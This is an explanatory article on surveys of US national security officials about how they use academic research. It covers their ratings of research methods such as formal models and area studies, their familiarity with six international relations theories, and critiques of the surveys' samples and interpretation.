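# Surveys of National Security Officials on Their Use of Academic Research

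## What the surveys ask and the terms they use

Since 2011, researchers in the United States have surveyed foreign and security policy officials about how often they use academic research, which kinds they find useful, and which theories they know. The officials, whom the researchers also call policymakers, are current and former government employees who make, analyse or carry out policy. The Teaching, Research and International Policy project (TRIP) at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, helped run the first survey and ran the two later ones. TRIP's *Policymaker Surveys* page lists 234 completed responses for 2011, 625 responses for 2017–18 and 291 for 2022.

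Researchers have built mathematical models of an AI race, in which rival developers or states trade off safety against speed. It is unclear whether these models reach officials directly or whether looser arguments in prose do. None of the three surveys asked about this, so their answers bear on it only by inference from how officials treat similar research.

### Why ask officials

Claims that an academic theory changed policy are common, and Goldgeier gives typical examples in *Policy Roundtable*. Nuclear strategists such as Thomas Schelling and Bernard Brodie worked out what mutual deterrence requires, including the idea of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because each could destroy the other in response. Samuel Huntington's "clash of civilizations" moved from academia into public debate. Goldgeier says the democratic peace, the theory that democracies do not go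 to war with one another, has influenced presidents since Woodrow Wilson. He cites Bill Clinton's 1994 National Security Strategy, which tied American safety to the spread of democracy.

Some of this is probably right, but when a sentence in a strategy document agrees with a theory, that is weak evidence that the theory influenced it. Clinton's staff might have wanted to promote democracy for other reasons and found the theory convenient, or they might never have come across it in its academic form.

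Asking officials is the most direct way to check whether they use academic research, and *Does Social Science Inform Foreign Policy?* (Avey, Desch and colleagues, 2022) defends surveying them on those grounds. For a long time researchers mostly asked academics instead. TRIP's first three surveys covered only academics, and Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* calls scholars' guesses about what officials want a terrible way to measure demand. Michael Desch, one of the two political scientists behind the 2011 survey of officials, noted on Policy@Manchester (2013) that a National Academy of Science study had called for assessments from the policymakers' point of view as early as 1971. Some members of Congress also doubted that political science deserved public funding, and Avey and Desch argued that scholars needed to know when their work matters in order to defend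 that funding.

The surveys rely on self-report, meaning what respondents say about their own reading and conduct. An official may have forgotten where an idea came from. Some will want to look well read, while others, in a profession that prizes experience, may prefer to look as if they never relied on academics, so it isn't clear whether the answers overstate or understate the use of research. One partial remedy is a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly give respondents different versions of a question and compare the answers. TRIP (2018) did this in the second survey by varying the share of experts who were said to favour a policy.

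### Four kinds of research

*2011 Policymaker Survey* (Avey and Desch, 2013) asked policymakers how useful they find eight ways of doing social science: theoretical analysis, quantitative analysis, policy analysis, area studies, historical case studies, contemporary case studies, formal models and operations research (the use of mathematics to plan things like logistics and search patterns). The question didn't define these terms, so each official had to decide what they meant. The closest definitions are in *Journal Article Database Codebook* (Maliniak, Peterson and colleagues, 2020), but they were written for TRIP's sorting of journal articles, and respondents had no reason to know them.

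A formal model is a mathematical argument in which the author specifies players, choices and payoffs and derives conclusions from them. Maliniak and colleagues count an article as formal modelling if it contains derived equations or diagrams such as game trees. They don't count simple arrow diagrams, nor do they count regression equations, which are the standard statistical way to estimate how one measured quantity varies with others.

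Quantitative research draws conclusions from numerical data, usually with statistics. The TRIP definition requires numbers for both the supposed cause and effect, and some attempt to connect them to a hypothesis, so a chart of rising defence budgets would count only as description.

A case study examines one or a few events in depth, such as the Cuban missile crisis, to test or develop a more general claim. Maliniak and colleagues classify detailed history without this aim as "descriptive". Officials probably did not make this distinction when they rated "historical case studies", and many presumably had a good history book in mind.

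Area studies is research on one region's politics, history, language and society. It is an odd entry in a list of methods because it is defined by its subject rather than by a technique. Maliniak and colleagues record an article's region separately from its method, and a statistical study of elections in Pakistan could reasonably count as both area studies and statistical research. Avey and Desch include area studies in their list of methods and again in a list of academic disciplines. TRIP changed the label to "Area Studies/Ethnography" in its 2017 list of methods, adding research based on close observation of a community, so a change in the rating between the two surveys might partly reflect the new wording.

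### One argument as a formal model and as prose

An arms race between two rival states, A and B, illustrates what a formal model is. Each state chooses whether to hold its forces at the present level or build more weapons, without first seeing the other's choice. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff and then B's. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters for the basic argument.

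| | B holds | B builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding, so A should build. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding, so A should still build. Building is better for A whatever B does, and since the table is symmetrical, the same is true for B. Both states build and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 if neither had built. Game theorists call any game with this order of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma.

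Each state wants an edge if its rival holds back and fears falling behind if its rival arms, so both arm and end up worse off than if neither had.

The prose version loses little of the main point, and most people would find it easier to remember. The formal version adds a way to find out when the conclusion fails. Suppose the payoff for building alone falls from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because a lead in weapons is worth less than it costs. A state that expects its rival to hold now does better by holding too (3 against 2.5), while a state that expects its rival to build still does better by building (2 against 1). There are now two stable outcomes, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects of the other, so the policy problem becomes one of reassurance.

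In another version, the payoffs are the original ones, but the states play every year without a known end. Each state values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's, and each holds until the other builds, after which it builds forever. Holding forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Breaking the arrangement gives 4 this year and 2 in every later year, which is worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Holding is at least as good when *d* is one half or more, so restraint can last between states that care enough about the future. That threshold is only as reliable as the invented payoffs used to calculate it, which is a fair complaint about many formal models.

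This exercise used no data. A quantitative study of arms races might gather the military spending of fifty pairs of rivals over a century and estimate how much one state's spending rises after the other's does. It could do so without specifying players and payoffs or deriving conclusions from them. Some research derives a hypothesis from a model and then tests it on data, and Maliniak and colleagues code such articles under both methods. Still, a reader can have good reason to trust one method and not the other. An official might, for example, want to know what sanctions achieved in the past hundred cases but have no patience for a theorem about sanctions.

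Much of the debate treats quantitative analysis and formal models as one category. Society for Political Methodology's *Which Methodologies Are Useful for Policy-Making?* reported the 2011 findings by grouping quantitative analysis, formal modelling and operations research as less useful to policymakers than case studies and area work. Two officials also grouped them when Avey and Desch asked for examples of useless research. One dismissed formal, game-theoretic and quantitative work in political science in a single phrase, and the other listed formal models next to regression analyses. Yet in both surveys that asked officials to rate the two separately, quantitative analysis was rated clearly higher than formal models. For a question about AI race models, the rating of formal models is the relevant one, and a finding about "technical" or "mathematical" research in general could mislead.

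### Kinds of use

"Using" research can mean several things. Carol Weiss, who studied the role of social research in American government, drew the distinctions that most later writers start from. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) sets out her typology, of which three categories matter most for the surveys.

Direct use, which Weiss called instrumental, is the application of a particular finding or argument to a particular decision. People usually picture this when they think of research being used, but Weiss thought it uncommon. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of her 1979 paper, lists the conditions it requires: a well-defined decision, officials with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. The findings must also be clear, fit the decision, arrive while the officials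 are still deciding, make sense to them and not offend strong political interests. Weiss acknowledged that single studies sometimes settle decisions, mostly narrow, low-level ones. The National Research Council gives a larger example, the census, whose results determine how many seats each state gets in Congress.

Background use, which Weiss calls conceptual use, occurs when research shapes how an official thinks about problems without deciding any one of them. Weiss believed research usually influenced officials this way. *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* cites Weiss's 1977 observation that officials turn to research more to orient themselves to a problem than to find its solution. Weiss didn't assume the effect was good, because ideas that spread this way lose their qualifications, and wrong ideas spread as well as right ones.

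Officials may also use research to support a decision already made, which Weiss counted as a form of tactical use. An official has chosen or inherited a policy and looks for a study to defend it. The National Research Council reasonably argues in favour of this use that once one side argues from evidence, its opponents find that evidence harder to ignore and may have to produce some of their own.

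Questionnaires measure some of these uses better than others. Direct use is the easiest to report, because the official can in principle name the study and the decision. Background use is much harder, because someone who took a course on deterrence in 1985 may not know which of their current assumptions came from it. It is also safe to claim, since no one can check a statement that research provides "intellectual background." Use as support is probably the hardest to report accurately. Few people will volunteer that they looked for a citation after making a decision, and some will sincerely remember the citation as a reason for it. The National Research Council doubts that users can sharply distinguish the ways they use knowledge.

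The wording of the surveys adds to the problem. Avey and Desch asked officials to choose the one description that best fitted their use of social science: it "directly applies", it provides intellectual background, or it helps to provide a common language. The last has no exact counterpart among Weiss's categories. It seems to mean shorthand that colleagues use with each other, such as "soft power" for influence by attraction. No option covered support for a decision already made, so officials who used research that way had to choose a more flattering answer or skip the question. TRIP kept the same three answers in 2017 but also asked how important it is to seek out academic research "to provide external support for policy". This question comes closer to covering that use, but a respondent can call such support important without admitting to having sought it.

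### Three positions and what each predicts

The 2011 survey, reported in the journal article *What Do Policymakers Want From Us?* (2014), arose from an old dispute about whether rigorous social science is also useful. The Stimson Center's *What the Last Century of Efforts to Bridge the Beltway/Ivory Tower Gap* (2023) traces the dispute to the early twentieth century. The survey allowed three positions in that dispute to be compared with what officials themselves say.

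On one view, science and policy are separate realms. Scholars look for general truths, while officials have to act quickly on particular cases, so neither should expect much from the other. If that is right, officials should report that they seldom use social science and should give every method similarly low ratings. Many should also say that scholars ought to stay out of policymaking, which was one of the answer choices in Avey and Desch's survey.

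Other scholars have held that the most scientific work is the most useful, and some, the Stimson Center notes, consider rigour a condition of relevance. They reason that advice helps only if it is correct, and that careful methods are the best way to get it correct. If they are right, officials should rate formal models and quantitative research highly, and above case studies and area studies, and many should say that research applies directly to their work.

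According to the trickle-down position, officials don't read technical research, but this doesn't matter because the research reaches them indirectly through teaching, the press, their staff or think tanks, much as an engineer benefits from physics papers without reading them. The Stimson Center disagrees, citing the Great Depression as proof that basic social science does not turn into usable advice unless someone works to apply it. The trickle-down position is narrower than Weiss's account of background use because it covers only ideas that come from technical research, while Weiss's covers ideas of any origin. It predicts that officials will rate technical methods poorly but still know the ideas those methods produced, mostly at second hand.

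Avey and Desch could test part of that. They asked about six theories, and officials who knew one could tick whether they had learned of it from scholarly books or articles, magazines, opinion pieces or colleagues. One of the six, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's "expected utility" approach, in which leaders weigh costs and benefits and act rationally on the result, grew out of formal modelling. Answers about it therefore offer the strongest evidence of the six for or against trickle-down.

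The answers could also fit none of the three positions. Officials might regularly use and value academic work but prefer history and regional knowledge to anything mathematical. That would match the view of the political scientist David Ricci, who said the tragedy of his discipline was that it became less useful in practice as it tried to become more scientific.

Trickle-down is the hardest of the three to refute this way. An assistant secretary may act on a memo from an analyst who learned a model in graduate school, but never have heard of the model and so honestly answer that it had no influence. Avey and Desch surveyed mainly senior people, but as Good Authority points out, junior staff do much of the work of taking up scholarship.

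## The 2011 survey of senior officials: which research methods they found useful

### Whom Avey and Desch asked

No public list exists of the people who make American national security policy, so Paul Avey and Michael Desch, political scientists at the University of Notre Dame, had to build one. They went through two government directories year by year, because each administration creates, merges and abolishes offices, and picked out the posts whose holders made, analysed or carried out policy. They left out posts that mainly involved management, coordination or legal advice. The selected posts date from 1989 to 2008, with an extra year for two newer agencies, and cover the administrations of George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton and George W. Bush.

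The survey covered seven agencies: the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, the National Security Council, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, for which it lists posts only up to 1998. The lowest eligible grade was GS-13 on the civil service pay scale, or lieutenant colonel in the armed forces. Many posts were far more senior, such as secretary of defense, service chief or ambassador to the United Nations.

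Avey and Desch found contact details for 915 people and wrote to them by post or email. Brent Scowcroft, a retired general who had been national security adviser to two presidents, signed the letter, and the researchers thought his name was indispensable to the response. Of the 244 people who replied, ten answered none of the substantive questions, which left 234, or about a quarter of those contacted.

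On average, the respondents were 59 years old and had spent 24 years in government. About 85% were men. 44% had been confirmed by the Senate, another 18% were political appointees who did not need confirmation, and 26% were senior career executives, generals or admirals. 59% said their main responsibility was making policy, and only 4% said it was analysis.

Among the respondents, 26% had a doctorate and 45% had trained mainly in international affairs or political science, so unfamiliarity with social science can't explain much of their views on it. Age might explain some of those views, because someone who was 59 in 2011 probably left graduate school around 1980, when programmes in the field required less mathematics than they do now.

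### How officials rated eight methods

About 210 people rated how useful eight social science research methods are to policymakers. The question was about policymakers in general, so an official who enjoyed game theory could still rate it as not useful to colleagues. The percentages in the table come from the university report, and the averages were calculated from those percentages using the researchers' scoring.

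| Method | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Not very useful | Not useful at all | Respondents | Average (3 to 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area studies | 66% | 31% | 3% | 0% | 209 | 2.63 |
| Contemporary case studies | 60% | 37% | 3% | 0% | 210 | 2.57 |
| Historical case studies | 54% | 42% | 4% | 0% | 210 | 2.50 |
| Policy analysis | 53% | 40% | 6% | 0% | 210 | 2.47 |
| Quantitative analysis | 18% | 53% | 23% | 7% | 209 | 1.81 |
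| Operations research | 16% | 48% | 29% | 7% | 207 | 1.73 |
| Theoretical analysis | 5% | 50% | 38% | 7% | 208 | 1.53 |
| Formal models | 4% | 36% | 46% | 13% | 209 | 1.31 |

In the journal article, Avey and Desch score "very useful" as 3, "somewhat useful" as 2, "not very useful" as 1 and "not useful at all" as 0. For formal models, the rounded percentages add up to 99, so the average is (3 × 4 + 2 × 36 + 1 × 46 + 0 × 13) / 99, or 1.31. The published figure, which uses the unrounded percentages, is 1.32. Averaging the scores treats the step from "not at all" to "not very" as equal to the step from "somewhat" to "very", which nobody can check. This probably makes little difference for formal models, since 82% of respondents chose one of the two middle answers.

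Around the same time, TRIP asked international relations scholars how useful they thought policymakers found each method. The scholars' average guess for formal models was 1.03, almost exactly "not very useful". They correctly expected formal models to rank low but somewhat underestimated how useful policymakers found them.

Area studies, policy analysis and both kinds of case study have average usefulness ratings of about 2.5. Quantitative analysis averages more than half a point lower. Avey and Desch (2013), in *What do policymakers want from academics?*, point out that formal models were the only method that more than half of respondents put in the bottom two categories. The figure was 59%, compared with 30% for quantitative analysis. Still, 71% of the officials thought quantitative analysis at least somewhat useful.

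Only 5% of officials called theoretical analysis very useful, and 45% put it in the bottom two categories. Most theory in international relations is written in words, not mathematics, so these results suggest that abstraction puts officials off at least as much as mathematics does. The evidence is weak, though, because the survey did not define "theoretical analysis."

Officials also rated economics highly, although it is the most mathematical of the social sciences. In a separate question about academic disciplines, 64% called the arguments and evidence of economics very useful, close behind history (70%) and area studies (69%). One respondent who listed complex statistical analysis among useless research made an explicit exception for economics. Good Authority reported that political science finished last among the disciplines, but in the university report's table it ranks seventh of thirteen,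 with 33% answering "very useful", ahead of law, psychology and sociology among others.

Respondents could also name one example of useful research and one of useless research, and game theory appeared in both lists. One official praised the work of Howard Raiffa and Thomas Schelling in game theory and systems analysis, and another listed Schelling and Arrow on strategic games. Schelling wrote mostly in prose with small payoff tables, so an official could admire his game theory without working through a proof. But one respondent called the time spent on computer modelling of international systems a complete waste, and another complained of analysis "more concerned about the elegance of the model than the policy utility". Avey and Desch say the hostile comments were more typical.

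Officials' hostility to quantitative research did not extend to opinion polling. Several named the Pew Research Center's surveys as useful, and one thought polling especially valuable in countries where people cannot speak freely. Officials can learn something new about a particular population from a poll, and they don't have to accept a theory to use it.

In *Policymakers follow pertinent academic research, but see much of it as irrelevant* (2014), Avey and Desch criticize scholars who apply technical methods across the board and for their own sake, with no clear idea of how the work would help anyone make policy. They deny that such methods are useless for policy.

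### Where officials get information and how they use research

The survey also asked officials how important various sources were in giving them the information they needed to do their jobs. Between 201 and 208 people answered for each source.

| Source | Very important | Somewhat important | Not very important | Not important at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classified government reports | 66% | 27% | 4% | 3% |
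| Newspapers | 64% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| Professional journals | 24% | 54% | 19% | 3% |
| Blogs, news sites and streaming | 22% | 49% | 26% | 3% |
| Academic books and articles | 18% | 56% | 20% | 6% |
| Trade books and popular magazines | 14% | 55% | 27% | 4% |
| Television and radio | 10% | 49% | 32% | 8% |

Almost as many officials rated newspapers very important as rated classified reports that way. 74% called academic books and articles at least somewhat important, but few put them first. This partly reflects what the question asked for, since an official who needs to know what happened in Karachi overnight will not find it in a journal.

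Officials drew on the arguments of social science more often than on its evidence. About 45% related its arguments to their work at least a few times a week, while 27% used its evidence that often. Only 7% said "never" to either question. The greater use of arguments might count slightly in favour of formal models, though the question did not separate mathematical arguments from other kinds.

When officials had to pick the best description of how they used arguments from social science, 69% chose intellectual background, 19% a common language and 13% direct application. The figures for evidence were 71%, 17% and 12%. About two dozen people reported direct use on each question. One respondent wrote that research helps to frame officials' thinking but does not directly influence decisions, which is close to Carol Weiss's account of background use. Half of the respondents said they acquired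 their most important intellectual skills through field or work experience, and 27% said through formal education.

Only 5% of officials thought international relations scholars should stay out of policymaking, while 87% wanted them as informal advisers and 72% as creators of new knowledge. These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that scholarship and policy are separate realms. Officials also ranked area studies highest and formal models lowest, which fits poorly with the idea that the most scientific work is the most useful.

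### Rank and education

People who cite the survey sometimes add that the most senior and best-educated officials are the most sceptical of technical work. The political scientist Henry Farrell's 2013 Monkey Cage blog post, *Why do policy makers hate international relations scholarship*, quoted a draft of the journal article, according to which higher-ranking officials were less likely to find formal models useful.

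The evidence that higher-ranking officials found formal models less useful is weak. Avey and Desch ran regressions to estimate how ratings varied with rank and education. For formal models, the coefficient on rank is −0.30 (standard error 0.17), meaning that higher-ranking officials gave lower ratings. This result is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.63 to +0.03, so the data are compatible with either a sizeable effect of rank or no effect.

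Testing several methods also increases the chance of a false positive. If rank made no difference to the ratings of any of eight methods, testing each at the 10% level would still give a 57% chance of at least one "significant" result, assuming the tests are independent (1 − 0.9⁸). The true figure would differ because ratings by the same people are not independent, but one result at this level is weak evidence that rank matters.

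The survey included hardly any junior officials, with only 12% of respondents below the senior executive service or the rank of general or admiral. The regression therefore mostly compares very senior officials with fairly senior ones, and it can't be used to infer what junior analysts think of methods such as game theory.

Officials' education was not significantly related to how they rated formal models. The finding that better-educated officials are more sceptical comes from their ratings of disciplines. An official's opinion of a discipline reflects its subject matter and professors as well as its methods, so that finding should not be applied to formal models.

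### How much the missing answers could matter

Of the 915 people contacted, 209 rated formal models, and 40% of those found them at least somewhat useful. Because each person chose whether to reply, the 209 were not a random sample, so the usual margin of error for a sample of that size, six or seven points, does not apply.

About 84 of the 209 officials who answered found formal models at least somewhat useful. The other 706 did not answer. If none of them would have agreed, the share among all 915 is 84/915, or 9%. If all of them would have agreed, it is (84 + 706)/915, or 86%. Without some assumption about the people who did not answer, the share could be anywhere in that range.

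Both extremes are implausible, but a smaller difference between respondents and nonrespondents could reverse the headline result. For a majority of the 915 to find formal models at least somewhat useful, 374 of the 706 who didn't respond, or 53%, would have to think so. That is 13 points higher than among those who answered, and a gap of that size is possible. The gap could also run the other way, since officials who answer professors' surveys about academic research are probably friendlier to it than average. In that case, the true share is below 40%.

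The survey is much more reliable on how the methods rank than on what share of officials found each one useful. About 203 respondents found area studies at least somewhat useful, 119 more than said so of formal models. To cancel that lead, the share finding formal models useful would have to be 17 percentage points higher than the share finding area studies useful among officials who did not answer Scowcroft's letter, and it is hard to think of a reason why it would be.

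### Objections to the sample

Critics have said more about whom Avey and Desch approached than about those who didn't reply. Writing for Good Authority, Ana O'Harrow and Michael Tierney of TRIP objected that the respondents came overwhelmingly from the Defense Department and were fairly senior. Tierney had himself helped design the survey.

O'Harrow and Tierney also measured demand using the Diplomacy Lab, a programme through which the State Department gives research projects to undergraduates. Of the 75 project requests they read, about 84% called for descriptive, historical or qualitative analysis, 12% called for quantitative skills, and none called for a formal model. This evidence comes from a different department and doesn't depend on self-report, because it records what officials requested. However, the State Department knew students would do the work. O'Harrow and Tierney suspect that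 officials asked for less technical research for that reason, though they had no evidence either way.

They also found the survey results surprising because agencies increasingly pay for technical research, which would be odd if their officials thought it useless. They cite the Minerva Initiative, a Defense Department programme that funds university social science, and the research agencies of the military and the intelligence community.

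Desch disputes the example of Minerva. In Carnegie Council's *A Debate* (2019), a public exchange with Farrell, he said that much of the programme initially ran through the National Science Foundation, an arrangement that did not produce what Defense Secretary Robert Gates had wanted. The U.S. Institute of Peace later replaced the foundation. His point is fair for Minerva but does not explain the other agencies' spending. A better reason for caution is that O'Harrow and Tierney describe demand for data, evaluations, and quantitative and experimental research, none of which need involve a formal model. Their objection therefore mostly concerns a method that officials rated fairly well anyway.

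Peter Dombrowski, a professor at the Naval War College, writes in Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* that defence officials are often frustrated by how imprecise social science is. He says cyber planners have spent at least a decade looking for better models and would love to be able to predict the effects of an operation. This demand for predictive models needn't contradict the survey, which measured officials' satisfaction with what scholars already supply. An official who badly wants a model that predicts an adversary's response may well rate the existing ones "not very useful".

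Staff may use models that their bosses don't see. This objection is the hardest to answer, because only 4% of these respondents were mainly analysts. Bridget Coggins, a political scientist in the same roundtable, doubts that Desch would find so little influence if he surveyed the CIA, the Congressional Research Service, congressional committee staff and the people who design war games.

Avey and Desch chose senior officials because they wanted to know what the people at the top thought. They accepted that other groups might answer differently and proposed repeating the survey with domestic policymakers, some of whom, they had heard, found technical political science relevant. They also joined TRIP in a further survey to explore the question (Center for Political Studies, 2018). That survey reached trade and development officials as well as security officials.

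### Desch's wider thesis and its critics

Desch sees the survey as one piece of evidence for a larger argument about the history of American political science. In *Technique Trumps Relevance*, Desch (2015) argues that the social sciences have tried to be both rigorous and useful since the early twentieth century, and that these aims often conflict. The conflict fades in wartime because the government needs help and scholars want to give it. It returns in peacetime, when universities have strong incentives to favour a narrow idea of rigour. He thinks security studies suffers as a result because its most useful work has combined several disciplines.

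Desch developed the argument in a book, *Cult of the Irrelevant* (2019). In his introduction to the roundtable on it, Galen Jackson notes that Desch wants scholars to start from a problem and choose a method to suit it, not to give up formal models or statistics. But Desch thinks models have done harm as well as being ignored. His main example is Schelling, whose abstract reasoning about bargaining he blames for bad advice on Vietnam.

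In the debate with Farrell, Desch cited data from the political scientist Lee Sigelman showing a decline in the share of *American Political Science Review* articles that made policy recommendations. Desch compared this decline with the rise of statistical and formal work in the discipline. He added that his own department had gone from one required methods course for doctoral students to five in ten years, which leaves less room for anything else.

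Coggins accepts that policy recommendations have become rarer but thinks the link with method is spurious. She argues that most articles now address a small part of a larger question, and that scholars are more careful about claiming to know what a government should do. She also complains that Desch compares average scholars today with the most influential individuals of the past. The 2011 survey can't settle this dispute because it measured opinion only once. Officials rated formal models poorly that year, but they may have rated them just as poorly in 1961.

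Dombrowski criticizes Desch's historical cases. He says Schelling was as rigorous as he was relevant, while Walt Rostow, the economic historian who advised on Vietnam, was equally relevant but much less rigorous. He does not think Desch traces either man's failures to his methods. Dombrowski's own explanation for the gap is that officials mostly want research that supports positions they already hold. If he is right, scholars would not make officials more willing to hear unwelcome conclusions by abandoning mathematics.

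Other readers agree with Desch. John Maurer, also of the Naval War College, shares his view that security studies has declined since the Cold War, and Jackson finds the history convincing enough to doubt that the discipline will change. Contributors to a later symposium were also divided. Travis and Shields write in *Introduction to the Symposium on National Security and Social Science* that Yagil Levy and Peter Feaver challenged the book, while Alan Okros and Rebecca Jensen largely agreed with it.

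Pepinsky, a political scientist who has worked with several parts of the foreign policy community, suspects that the two sides are measuring different things. Some people look for famous scholars with big ideas, and others for narrow analytical work that helps an agency with its operations. He has found plenty of demand for the narrow work. The 2011 survey was better suited to detecting the big ideas because its respondents were so senior.

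Farrell and Desch disagree about whether method matters much. In his 2013 post, Farrell blamed the gap on scholars' choice of topics, their lack of incentives to reach the public and a shortage of places to publish for it. Avey and Desch replied that they agreed sophisticated methods did not inherently conflict with public interest. By 2019 Farrell had more evidence, because The Monkey Cage had moved to the *Washington Post* and published short, plain articles by thousands of political scientists. In surveys of its contributors, more than 40% said that people in the relevant policy community had contacted them unprompted after a piece appeared. Farrell also said that the public was as interested in quantitative as in qualitative research once editors had made it intelligible.

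Desch objected that scholars were reporting on their own influence. When he and TRIP asked officials, academic blogs were much less influential than professional foreign policy outlets. Farrell answered that officials often don't know they are reading an academic blog. A junior State Department official who needs to brief a political appointee on an African country may forward a Monkey Cage piece, but will present it as a *Washington Post* article.

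If that happens often, surveys of senior officials will understate how much academic work reaches them. This would not mean that officials are reading formal models. Farrell's editors cut each piece to about 800 words and remove the jargon, so when a piece is based on a formal model, the official it eventually reaches gets a prose account of the model's conclusion.

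## The 2011 survey: which theories and scholars officials knew

Avey and Desch also asked the officials about six theories. In one respect, these questions test academic influence better than the ratings of methods do, because an official who dislikes formal models may still have picked up an idea from one. The researchers first asked whether respondents were familiar with each theory. They then asked those who said yes how they had learned of it, how confident they were in it, how useful they thought it was to policymakers, and whether it influenced their own government work.

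### The six theories

The six theories included mutual assured destruction, the democratic peace and Bueno de Mesquita's expected utility approach, in which leaders weigh advantages and disadvantages. Huntington argued in his clash of civilizations theory that civilizations, not states, will probably be the main actors in world politics. Population-centric counterinsurgency is the theory that insurgents should be fought by protecting civilians first and relying less on conventional force than on other instruments of government. Structural realism, developed by the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, explains what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them and much less by their domestic politics.

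| Theory | Familiar with it | Confident in it | Think it useful | Say it influences their work | Influenced, as a share of everyone asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual assured destruction | 99% | 86% | 86% | 56% | 54% |
| Clash of civilizations | 90% | 37% | 69% | 32% | 27% |
| Population-centric counterinsurgency | 70% | 85% | 90% | 65% | 45% |
| Structural realism | 69% | 52% | 70% | 54% | 36% |
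| Democratic peace | 56% | 63% | 65% | 47% | 26% |
| Expected utility | 21% | 56% | 60% | 45% | 9% |

The confidence, usefulness and influence columns cover only people who knew the theory, and the first two combine the "very" and "somewhat" answers. The last column is the approximate number of people who reported an influence, divided by the number who answered the familiarity question.

Among the officials who knew expected utility theory, 45% said it influenced their work, almost the same as the 47% for the democratic peace. But only 44 people answered the influence question for expected utility, so about 20 officials reported being influenced by it, or about 9% of the 220 who answered the familiarity question. The same calculation gives about 54% for mutual assured destruction (122 of 224) and 26% for the democratic peace (58 of 224).

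At most 45 people answered the follow-up questions on expected utility, so one person's answer changes a percentage by about two points. Even if the 44 had been a random sample of officials who knew the theory, the 95% confidence interval around 45% would run from roughly 31% to 60%. That range includes the influence figure for every other theory except population-centric counterinsurgency.

Selection also biases a comparison of the two percentages in favor of the lesser-known theory. Nearly everyone knew mutual assured destruction, so its 56% comes from a group that includes officials whose jobs had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Officials who knew Bueno de Mesquita's approach by name had probably studied political science and taken an interest in it.

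Officials could find a theory useful without believing it. Of those who knew the clash of civilizations, 37% were at least somewhat confident in it, but 69% called it at least somewhat useful to policymakers. The gap was smaller for structural realism but in the same direction. The survey did not ask why, but a theory that an official thinks is wrong can still provide a shared vocabulary, and foreign leaders may believe it. One respondent wrote that even a demonstrably false perspective can have explanatory power if someone powerful thinks it is true.

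Population-centric counterinsurgency had the highest ratings for usefulness and influence among officials who knew it. Timing probably helped a lot, because the United States was fighting insurgents in Afghanistan in 2011 and its army had written the theory into a field manual. The theory is also the least academic of the six. The writers whom the survey gave as examples included David Galula, a former French army officer, John Nagl, a former American army officer, and Douglas Blaufarb, a former CIA officer. The high ratings are therefore weak evidence of how officials treat research by professors.

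Respondents could have claimed to know theories that they didn't, and the list included no invented theory to detect this. Still, 79% said they were not familiar with expected utility, so the urge to look well read can't have been overwhelming. A bigger problem is that the familiarity question gave only the theories' names, and the one-sentence descriptions came later, with the question about confidence. An official could therefore hold a view very close to expected utility and truthfully say that they had never heard of it.

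### How officials met the theories

Respondents could tick as many sources as applied. The options differed between theories, and a dash in the table means the survey didn't offer that option.

| Theory | Books or scholarly articles | Policy magazines | Opinion pieces | Government documents | Colleagues | Respondents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual assured destruction | 59% | 69% | 65% | – | 56% | 221 |
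| Clash of civilizations | 39% | 64% | 32% | – | 51% | 202 |
| Population-centric counterinsurgency | 40% | – | 82% | 45% | 72% | 156 |
| Structural realism | 47% | 32% | 49% | – | 54% | 152 |
| Democratic peace | 42% | – | 67% | 37% | 44% | 123 |
| Expected utility | 33% | 51% | 38% | – | 51% | 45 |

The 47% figure for structural realism is the share who had read Waltz's book *Theory of International Politics*. His scholarly articles were a separate option, and 37% had read them.

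Mutual assured destruction was the only theory that a majority of respondents had encountered in scholarly work. For every theory, at least one less academic source reached more respondents than the books did. Huntington, for example, published his thesis in *Foreign Affairs*, a magazine widely read in Washington, before expanding it into a book. The article had been read by 64% of respondents and the book by 39%.

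These figures are higher than a pessimist about academic reading would expect. Almost half of the people who knew structural realism said they had read Waltz's book, about 71 people, or a third of everyone surveyed. The book has almost no mathematics but is highly abstract. One respondent listed it as useless and complained that it was as abstract now as it had been in college. Some of the other 70 may have misremembered reading it.

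The options did not include a university course, which is odd because teaching is one of the main ways technical research is supposed to reach officials. A respondent who first heard of Waltz in a lecture had to tick a book or a colleague, or leave the question blank.

Only about 15 people, or 7% of those asked, had read the books or journal articles in which Bueno de Mesquita set out his approach. More had read about it in *Foreign Affairs*, which does not publish game theory proofs, or had heard about it from colleagues. Second-hand sources had reached more people than first-hand ones, as the trickle-down position predicts, but still only a few dozen.

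Age may explain part of this. Bueno de Mesquita's first major book on the approach, *The War Trap*, appeared in 1981, about when the average respondent would have left graduate school. But Huntington's thesis came out in 1993, and 90% knew it. Officials evidently learn some theories in mid-career, at least when a theory is short, controversial and published in a magazine they already read.

### Why the democratic peace spread

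Joseph Kruzel, a political scientist who became a deputy assistant secretary of defense under Clinton, thought the democratic peace had caught on in Washington because it was simple, and that its statistical support had little to do with it. Scholars who value quantitative research can reply that many other simple ideas about war and peace were available, and that this one had an unusually good record when researchers tested it. Ray and Russett (1996), in *The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies*, count it among the lines of research that could support accurate political predictions. They note that the theory implies that tension will fall when the autocratic side in a confrontation becomes more democratic, and that some people had drawn this implication before the Cold War ended.

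The survey can't fully separate the two explanations because its option for scholarly reading grouped Immanuel Kant's 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace* with the work of the political scientists Michael Doyle and Bruce Russett. Someone who had read only Kant would have ticked the same box as someone who had worked through Russett's statistics.

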